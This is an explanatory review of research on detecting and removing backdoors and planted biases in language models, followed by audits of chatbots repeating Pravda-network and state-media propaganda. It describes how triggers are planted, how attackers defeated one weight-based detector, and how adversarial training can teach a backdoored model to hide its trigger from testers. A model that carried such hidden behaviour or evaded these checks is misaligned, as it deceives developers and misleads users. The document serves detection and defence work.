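Microsoft researchers have developed a scanner for models whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical tool. The underlying paper is *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues. The scanner does not need to know the trigger or what it does, and relies on the tendency of models to memorise their poison. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, describe how it works:

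1. It makes the model generate text under 510 different settings, in the hope that some of the memorised poison comes out.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this text as candidate triggers.
3. It ranks the candidates by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Triggers tend to attract unusual amounts of attention.
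4. It adds each leading candidate to ordinary prompts and compares the answers with and without it.

According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. But it can only find poison that the model has memorised. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorisation. According to *ToxScreen*, the scanner also assumes that the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it isn't designed for triggers that vary or move around.

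The inspector in *ToxScreen* has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. The simplest search inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Ranking first can also be weak evidence that a candidate is the trigger. In one model, 97% of random tokens produced the same misbehaviour as the trigger. Three searches that were more sophisticated adjusted a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour, but they never found the trigger, only phrases that broke the model's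 safety training in general.

To separate triggers from such phrases, *ToxScreen* measures how strongly a prompt is coupled to the weights behind the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request:

suppression ratio = coupling with the candidate phrase ÷ coupling without it

A planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, which lowers the ratio. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the misleading phrases and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

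Some of the ToxScreen models are closer to a slanted chatbot. They write negatively about Elon Musk when he comes up, and the strongest version at each model size did so in 55% to 100% of answers about him. The prompt contains no added phrase that a search could find, so an inspector who does not already suspect a bias about Musk would not know which topic to test.

### Biases without a trigger

Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's released scanner on 18 models, each poisoned to insert a chosen name whenever it did a certain kind of task, such as writing verse. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median suspicion score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 for eight clean models. The scanner flagged two of four other models that did have triggers.

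This result differs from the 36 detections out of 41 mostly because the kind of poison was different. The first step of the scan worked on the 18 models. It extracted fragments of the planted content from every one, and in seven the content itself reached the list of ten leading candidates. The later steps failed because the scanner is built to find triggers, and adding a string to a prompt changes nothing when the task itself sets off the bias.

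The two misses among the four models with triggers are harder to dismiss. A scanner that catches 36 models in 41 would catch two or fewer of four about 8% of the time, so the misses could be bad luck. The four models may also have been harder to catch than the original 41.

Sun and colleagues propose a different method, which compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and find the three kinds on which their next-token probabilities differ most. They then have both models answer those prompts and look for words or phrases that only the fine-tuned model uses. For each one they calculate

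coverage = fine-tuned model's answers that contain the phrase ÷ all its answers on that task

and flag the model if any phrase reaches 60%.

The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. In many of the models it missed, the attack had not worked well. It found 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its answers.

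The list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the method judged 100 of the 108 Llama models clean. An attacker who rotated among five names for the same thing also escaped detection. Two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems went undetected because the base model already used that word in its poems.

That last failure matters for the invented case of medicines A and B, because a chatbot that wrongly calls the combination safe uses only ordinary words, which the base model would probably use in other answers about medicines. A mild brand preference would also fall far below the 60% threshold. The method is better suited to finding a name that does not belong in an answer than to finding a false claim or a change of emphasis.

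### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

Three other methods also compare the suspect model with one the inspector trusts, but they look for differences in weights, internal activity and output probabilities.

Khilar's method reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. It first subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For every token in the vocabulary, it then calculates how strongly those changes affect the early layers' response to that token. The raw result is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with the same token in several clean fine-tuned models:

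score = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean models) ÷ spread in clean models

The method's guess is the token with the highest score. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, that token was part of the trigger. These backdoors made small models agree with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city. One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. One attacker left the first 13 layers untouched while planting the backdoor and filled them with random noise afterwards. Another trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. In both cases the backdoor worked as well as before, but the method no longer named the trigger. These attackers controlled the whole training process, so the failures matter more for a model from an unknown publisher than for one that an honest developer trained on poisoned text.

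Model size may be a bigger obstacle, since Khilar tested only models with well under a billion parameters. He cites earlier work on a different detector that also examined only a model's weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, that detector scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the internal activity of two models. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of new prompts and look for the groups on which the models still differ most.

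One model had a planted backdoor that activated when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter differed from ordinary prompts by about six standard deviations, so an inspector could have got close to the trigger without guessing it. Across eight backdoored models, the method scored 0.40 to 0.85 on a measure of how high it ranked the relevant groups, while random ordering would have scored 0.16 to 0.31.

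The list of 518 groups somewhat favours the method. Another model wrote the list without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some.

Political censorship is closer to a slanted answer, and the signal for it was much weaker in two Chinese models. Qwen2.5 scored 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random ordering, and none of DeepSeek's relevant groups ranked in the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues also exclude behaviour that has no narrow trigger, because the clean copy would learn it from ordinary prompts. A false claim about two obscure medicines might still stand out, since few ordinary prompts mention them, but a general preference in how a model discusses politics probably would not.

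In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) tried to make a hidden preference more obvious. They planted a liking for owls in one model and for the drink Fanta in another. Each model showed its preference when someone asked about the subject and almost never otherwise. The researchers then froze the weights of a copy of the base model and attached a small trainable part that acts like 16 extra tokens before every prompt. They trained this part so that the copy would reproduce the suspect model's output probabilities on 5,000 unrelated prompts.

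The attached part is too small to copy everything that fine-tuning changed, so it mainly learns the strongest consistent change. If that change is a preference for Fanta, the copy brings up Fanta in answers where the suspect model would not. This makes the preference easier for automated auditors to find. One of them, Petri, is an AI agent that questions a model in many situations. The researchers told it to look for preferences, but not which ones.

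| Planted preference | Model | Petri sessions that found it in the suspect | Sessions that found it in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 37% | 70% |
| Fanta | Llama, 3 billion | 33% | 100% |
| Owls | Qwen, 4 billion | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta | Qwen, 4 billion | 8% | 47% |

The improvement is large, but the way Talaei and colleagues planted the preferences probably helped. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to favour owls or Fanta, then trained the suspect model to match the teacher's output probabilities on other subjects. The attached part acts on a model in much the same way as that instruction. They acknowledge that ordinary data poisoning may spread a bias more widely through the model, which could make the method less effective.

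All the comparison methods also depend on a clean reference model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the base model already has it, and subtracting one model from the other removes its trace. Haselhorst and colleagues can use an unrelated public model instead, but that model may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. The methods are therefore most useful for poison that entered during fine-tuning.

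| Method | What the inspector needs | Does it find a bias that has no trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | The weights | Not in 18 tries |
| Token search in *ToxScreen* | The weights and a behaviour to look for | Only if the inspector already suspects its subject |
| Khilar's reading of the weights | The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned models | Not designed to |
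| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of activations | Internal activations and a clean public model | Weak signs of political censorship |
| Talaei and colleagues' distillation | Output probabilities and the base model | Yes, for two preferences |
| Sun and colleagues' comparison of answers | Output probabilities and the base model | Yes, if the same new words recur in most answers |

### Asking the model questions

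Questioning a model takes much less work than examining its internals, and any user can do it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that question-based audits failed to expose a planted bias unless the auditor already knew whom it served. Petri did better in Talaei and colleagues' experiment, scoring 33% to 37% on the original Llama models, but the preference in those models was visible to anyone who raised the subject, and Petri had been told to look for one.

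In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing contest. Some researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and others, with different levels of access to the model, tried to identify it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Auditors could recover the objective with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler patterns called features. People can then read the text that activates each feature and try to work out what it represents.

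*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to pick out the suspicious feature from all the others.

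### False alarms when poisoning is rare

A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models may look reliable, but 13 is a very small test. If its true false-alarm rate is f, then

chance of no false alarms in 13 clean models = (1 − f)^13

This chance is still 5% when f is about 21%, so at the usual 95% confidence the test cannot rule out that the scanner wrongly flags one clean model in five.

That would make the scanner almost useless if poisoning is rare. Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which one in a thousand is poisoned. Nobody knows the real proportion, so this is only an illustration. A scanner that catches 36 poisoned models in 41 would find 88 of the 100, and the number of false alarms would depend on f:

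| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Poisoned models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 21,000 | 88 | 0.4% |
| 3.3%, or one in 30 | about 3,300 | 88 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 88 | 47% |

The middle row uses the rate that Sun and colleagues measured for their own method. One false alarm in 30 is weak evidence, since the true rate could be as high as about 15%. To show with the same confidence that a scanner's rate is below 0.1%, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

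False alarms do less harm when an inspector can check them easily. If a scanner reports a possible trigger, the inspector can put it in a prompt and see how the model responds. The inspector can't check a slanted answer as simply, because clean models can give slanted answers too.

### What outsiders can do with a closed chatbot

Outsiders cannot use most of these methods when a company keeps its model's weights private. Talaei and colleagues call extending their method to such models an open problem. Sun and colleagues' method works without those weights. It uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which many companies supply to programmers, but it also needs the base model.

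Outsiders can still ask the same set of questions each time the company releases a new version. Some questions should cover subjects that an attacker might target, such as medicines, brands or elections, and others should cover similar subjects that nobody has an obvious reason to target. If answers change for one brand but not for comparable brands, the change is worth investigating. Outsiders should also turn off web search where possible, so that new web pages do not affect the answers.

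Small changes require a lot of questions. For a preference that starts near 50%, a rough formula for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d is

answers needed from each version ≈ 4 ÷ d²

The brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their largest model raised its score by 11.2 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. An outsider would need about 320 answers from each version of a chatbot to detect a change as large as the first, and about 7,600 to detect one as small as the second. These estimates assume that the answers are independent, so asking one question 7,600 times would be much less informative than asking thousands of different questions.

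A false claim is easier to find for someone who already suspects it. If a chatbot wrongly says in 5% of its answers about medicines A and B that they are safe together, 59 independent questions about the pair would give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. But outsiders would have to think of asking about that pair.

Testers cannot tell from a change between versions what caused it. The company may have rewritten the pre-prompt or chosen different training examples. Comparing versions would also miss any bias that was already there when testing began.

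### Removing a backdoor

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model on examples of the opposite behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did. Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger is much harder.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence of this. The researchers showed that backdoors could survive standard safety training. They also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Haselhorst and colleagues note that this can teach a model to hide its trigger. The model then passes the developer's tests but still misbehaves when the real trigger appears, which leaves the developer worse informed than before. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a simple test of a backdoored model's activations could predict when it was about to misbehave.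 This could help a developer block bad answers while the model is in use, but it does not remove the backdoor.

More recent methods try to disrupt unknown backdoors. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on extra harmless data and then make it unlearn that data. They report that this also removes existing backdoors, cutting the attack success rate to about 1% while keeping accuracy on clean prompts at about 99%. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a related approach, based on internal mechanisms that different backdoors may share.

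*BackFlush* criticises other defences for requiring a clean reference model, but its own detection step needs one too. That step trains a new backdoor into both the suspect model and a clean one, then checks whether the suspect model starts with a lower training error, on the theory that a model with one backdoor will learn another more easily. Rachapudi and colleagues designed their method to remove backdoors that attackers had planted by fine-tuning. A low attack success rate on such backdoors does not show that the method would remove a false claim that a model had learned from thousands of web pages.

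Another approach is to find the part of the model that produces the planted behaviour and switch it off. *LLM Forensics* suppressed the change of language by switching off certain features, but the features that best recognised the trigger did not always control the response. Khilar had a similar result with weights. When he restored all the weights that his method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the weights that reveal a trigger may contribute little to making it work.

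*ToxScreen* tested a cruder version, pruning, which deletes parts of the model in the hope of disabling the backdoor before the model loses its general abilities. This partly worked for backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge.

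Pruning did not work for slanted answers. Deleting half of the attention heads or of another kind of component cut the rate of planted negative answers from 46% to about 26%, but the general-knowledge score fell from 58% to about 44%. When the researchers deleted 90%, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%. Some of that rise may come from the damage itself, since a badly damaged model can produce hostile text even without a planted slant. A developer who finds a planted slant may therefore have to return to an earlier version of the model or retrain it without the poisoned data.

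## Audits of chatbots in public use

An audit of a public chatbot tests the product people use, including its web search and all of its developer's later training. The audits most relevant to poisoning check whether chatbots repeat false claims from state propaganda. Two from the first half of 2025 used claims from the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites and produced very different figures.

### The Pravda network

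The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The French agency Viginum first identified it in 2024, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Viginum named TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as the network's administrator. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, using software to translate it into dozens of languages.

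The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. Its researchers sampled ten of the network's 97 sites for 48 hours each in January and early February 2025 and counted 2,134 articles. The estimate is rough, since more than half of those articles came from one Serbian-language site. It is probably too low, because the sample missed the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard gives the same figure as the number of articles published in 2024, but the American Sunlight Project did not count that year's articles. Many of the articles are copies or translations of one another, and NewsGuard found only 207 provably false claims across the whole network.

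Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 monthly visitors for one English-language site and 1,006 for another, compared with 14.4 million for the website of the state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had 43 followers on average.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network "may have been" built to flood language models with pro-Russian text, a tactic it called LLM grooming. It inferred this intent from the network's large output, its small readership, and sites that hardly seem designed for people, with no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. Its report also lists two other explanations. The operators may simply want to spread pro-Russian material as widely as possible, or they may hope that people will believe a claim after seeing it on several apparently separate sites.

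NewsGuard treats the aim as confirmed. It quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was being discussed, but NewsGuard's only link between Dougan and the network is that the sites repeated stories of his. The technical evidence is also ambiguous. DFRLab found that the English-language site gives crawlers a full list of its pages. Such a list helps crawlers that collect training data, but it also helps any site appear in search results.

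The network can also reach chatbots through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. About half were in the Russian edition and 580 in the Ukrainian one. A developer who blocked every Pravda site would still collect any false statements that Wikipedia editors had taken from them.

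### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question ("innocent"), a question that assumed the claim was true ("leading"), and a request intended to produce misinformation ("malign"), in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine had never banned Donald Trump's social network, which was not available there.

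In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that the press had already debunked, and five concerned details so obscure that they appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers entered every prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

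| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counts as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Prompts made public | A few examples | All |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that cite the network | 12.4% | 8% |

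The two audits found fairly similar rates of citation, so the network's pages seem to have appeared in searches about as often in both. The audits differed widely in how often the answers endorsed the claims, or in how the testers classified the answers.

### Why the figures differ

Hostile wording could explain much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's answers (150) came from malign prompts, and 151 answers repeated a false claim. NewsGuard does not break the result down by prompt style, so malign prompts could account for most of the false answers. They cannot account for all of them, because four chatbots also gave a false answer to the neutral question of whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard says its three prompt styles reflect how people use chatbots. Some users do want help with propaganda, but the average across the three styles is weak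 evidence of how often chatbots give false answers to someone who just asks a question.

The choice of claims probably explains only part of the gap between the two audits. Alyukov and colleagues collected 160 answers to five of NewsGuard's prompts. Even if all 21 of their false answers had come from those prompts, the rate would have been 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33.6%. The five prompts may have been easier than the rest, and NewsGuard tested more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also ran their audit nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, so a chatbot with web search could have found NewsGuard's corrections.

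The coding rules probably explain another part of the gap. A chatbot might answer that Ukraine reportedly banned Truth Social but that nobody has confirmed it. NewsGuard would count this answer as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues probably would not. NewsGuard's stricter rule is defensible because a reader may remember the claim and forget the caveat.

Alyukov and colleagues make the stronger accusation that NewsGuard counted answers as failures even when they flagged a claim as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, such answers count as debunks, so the accusation looks overstated. But NewsGuard withheld the full list of prompts and each chatbot's score, so nobody outside the company can check how its analysts applied the rules. Alyukov and colleagues published everything needed to repeat their test, so their 5% figure is more trustworthy for the questions they asked,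 although 13 questions are too few to establish a general rate.

### Data voids and their limits

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite the Pravda network because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. If only Pravda sites have written about some detail of a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia, a chatbot that searches for it has no other source to cite. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims cited the network, compared with 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 of 160 about the most obscure claims. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions. They recommend filling the gaps with reliable reporting and having search engines warn chatbots when good sources are scarce.

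This convincingly explains the citations, but citations come from retrieval. A model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without a link, so counting links cannot show whether grooming works through training.

The false answers also fit the explanation less well than the citations do. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the links to the Pravda network came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were making things up, because several supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses. But a leading question already contains the claim, so several chatbots could support it even if it was not in their training data or search results.

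Data voids and manipulation are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues reason that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything, though they acknowledge that a campaign could target voids or create them. A network that copies everything will also fill many voids by accident, with almost no extra effort.

Of the 30 answers in their audit that cited the network without using it to support a false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports".

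### NewsGuard's later audits

NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims in the news, including claims from outside the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated 35% of false claims in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard attributes to the spread of web search. The remainder, the share of claims they refuted, rose from 51% to 65%. The shares of repeated and refuted claims both rose because the chatbots had become more willing to answer.

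| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | 11 | Over 28% | Not public | Not public |
| May 2026 | 11 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The July figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The jump from 20% to 35% the following month is too sudden to reflect a general decline in the models. A more likely cause is that NewsGuard tests claims then in the news, which vary in how hard they are to refute. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January used only ten claims, so one or two difficult ones could noticeably change the result.

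NewsGuard published its August 2025 audit in September and, for the first time, named each chatbot's score. Euronews (2025) lists false-answer rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, and 40% for both ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot. Perplexity's rate rose from zero to 46% in a year. The audit tested ChatGPT-5, according to NewsGuard (2025). Ten claims in three wordings would make 30 questions per chatbot, in which case Claude's 10% represents three false answers.

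Both 2026 audits included ChatGPT-5.2 and added the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to the ten from the year before. NewsGuard does not give the versions of the other chatbots. Readers have to request the full reports through a form. For the May audit, NewsGuard did not publish even the overall rate, so readers cannot tell from the public figures whether chatbots improved this year.

### Chatbots compared with web search

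A chatbot's failure rate is easier to judge next to that of a search engine, which is the alternative for most people. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots and four search engines for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Unlike NewsGuard's own audits, the test included no malign prompts.

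The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR does not give their versions. On average, they refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a refutation, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. The remaining quarter includes both muddled and completely wrong answers. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

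For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The standard was generous to both, since a search engine could pass with a single good link on the first page, which a user might never open, and a chatbot could pass with one caveat near the end of a long answer. Meta AI repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

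The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries refuted most of the stories, Bing's failed to refute most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions.

Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many "failed" responses still gave useful context. The first objection is fair, because the test shows how these products handle known propaganda, not how often users come across it. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing a summary for them. Companies can therefore fix the responses to a published audit's questions without fixing anything else, so a later audit needs new questions.

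Testers also get very different rates depending on how much of an answer they check. NPR checked the central claim. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers an audit in which Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Neither figure measures propaganda, and a long answer has more chances to include an error than a short one.

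### What a wrong answer leaves open

When a chatbot says that Ukraine banned Truth Social, it may have found the claim in a search, learned it in training or accepted the premise of the question. The links it lists show what the search found, but not whether the answer depends on it. For example, NewsGuard saw one chatbot correctly reject a story about a US base in Greece while listing three Pravda articles that promoted it.

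In NPR's test, Claude's wrong answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its right ones did. That suggests the sources caused the errors, but there may also have been few good sources on those questions. The cause is also uncertain in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, which describes chatbots whose citations leaned to the political left but does not establish whether the model, its search system or the web was responsible.

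Dates can sometimes rule out training data as the source of a chatbot's answer. The story about the Azov battalion appeared in February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. Pretraining can take months, so the chatbots must have found the story by searching or taken it from the question. Most of NPR's stories were probably also too new to be in training data. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-5.5, for example, ended in December 2025. Some of the Pravda network claims that NewsGuard tested were up to three years old and could have been in training data. But these audits mostly test retrieval, so a low failure rate is weak evidence about whether training data can be poisoned.

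### Separating training from retrieval

The simplest way to separate the two is to ask the same questions with web search on and off. The claims have to be older than the model's training data, and some should be inventions that nobody has ever published. The invented claims show how often a chatbot will agree with any false premise:

effect of retrieval = false answers with search on − false answers with search off

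effect of training = false answers about published claims − false answers about invented claims, both with search off

The second result could be negative, because a model may have learned the corrections along with the claim. Morgan Wack, a researcher quoted by NPR, and colleagues have found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers to such questions.

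This design needs many more claims than the existing audits used. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-answer rate of 10% from one of 5%, testers would need to ask about roughly 430 different claims in each group. Even the 207 false claims that NewsGuard found on the Pravda network would be too few.

Testers could also compare model versions whose training data end at different times. For example, a false story that first appeared in February 2026 could be in the pretraining data of GPT-6 Astra but came too late for GPT-5.5. If the newer model gave false answers about the story more often with search off, that would suggest that it learned the story in training. Because the two models differ in many other ways, testers would also have to check that the newer model did not do worse on older false stories that both could have learned.

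A third approach is to search open training corpora for the claims. Li and colleagues have collected 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, which researchers could use as a reference for such searches. Finding an article in a corpus shows only that a model could have learned from it. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train one model with the articles and another without them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose training data was filtered to remove Russian state propaganda, including Russian-language text on certain subjects where the law suppresses other opinions. Training a second model on the unfiltered data would complete the comparison.

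### State media in training data

The closest field evidence on training concerns Chinese state media. In a July 2026 *Nature* article that combined six studies, Waight and colleagues first searched the training corpus CulturaX for text that matches state media. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in the corpus.

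In the second study, the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had trained on such text. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested the effect of this text by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on little Chinese. They trained one copy on news articles that the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then trained each copy, in English, to act as an assistant. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the government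 than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer described China as a democracy and not an autocracy, while the original model's answer had described it as autocratic.

Unlike in Graf and colleagues' experiment with brands, a clear slant remained after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning was in English and may have done little to correct answers in Chinese. The researchers also added the articles in a concentrated dose at the end of pretraining, and they acknowledge that they do not know how closely this resembles the training of a commercial model.

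The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so for the fourth study they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. If state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each prompt had used, and chose the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%. When another model judged the pairs, it chose the answer from the Chinese prompt more often for the larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

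The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press, the more chatbots tended to favour its government when answering in its language rather than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, so the pattern is not confined to older models.

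Waight and colleagues say that none of the studies is decisive alone. The comparison between countries is only correlational, and people may write more favourably about their own government for reasons other than state control. In the Llama experiment, even ordinary Chinese text made answers more favourable, so such text could account for part of the difference between languages in commercial models. The case rests on the combined findings that text from state-controlled media is in open corpora, that commercial models can complete it, that training on it shifts a model's answers, and that commercial models show the expected shift.

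This is good evidence that what a government publishes can influence chatbots it does not control. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, so this is not evidence of successful poisoning. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, keeps its wording consistent, and uses a language with little other training text and few speakers abroad.

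The Pravda network publishes a lot and repeats itself, but its English pages compete with a huge amount of independent reporting. DFRLab counted about 40,000 of these pages in Common Crawl, far fewer than the 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX that matched state media. The network also has sites in Serbian and Basque. Alyukov and colleagues and NPR both asked their questions in English, so neither audit tested the languages in which the network would have the least competition.

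## Reported incidents and what they show

Most reported incidents start with someone who planted text or planned to, unlike audits, which start with a chatbot's answers and look for a cause. In these incidents, it is hard to tell whether any answers changed. If they did, investigators still need to determine whether the text altered the model's weights or only the input it used to answer.

### An invented hot-dog champion

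In the clearest case, a stunt in early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about which tech journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Schneier (2026) quotes Germain's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on his security blog. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results all repeated the ranking when Germain asked about it, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

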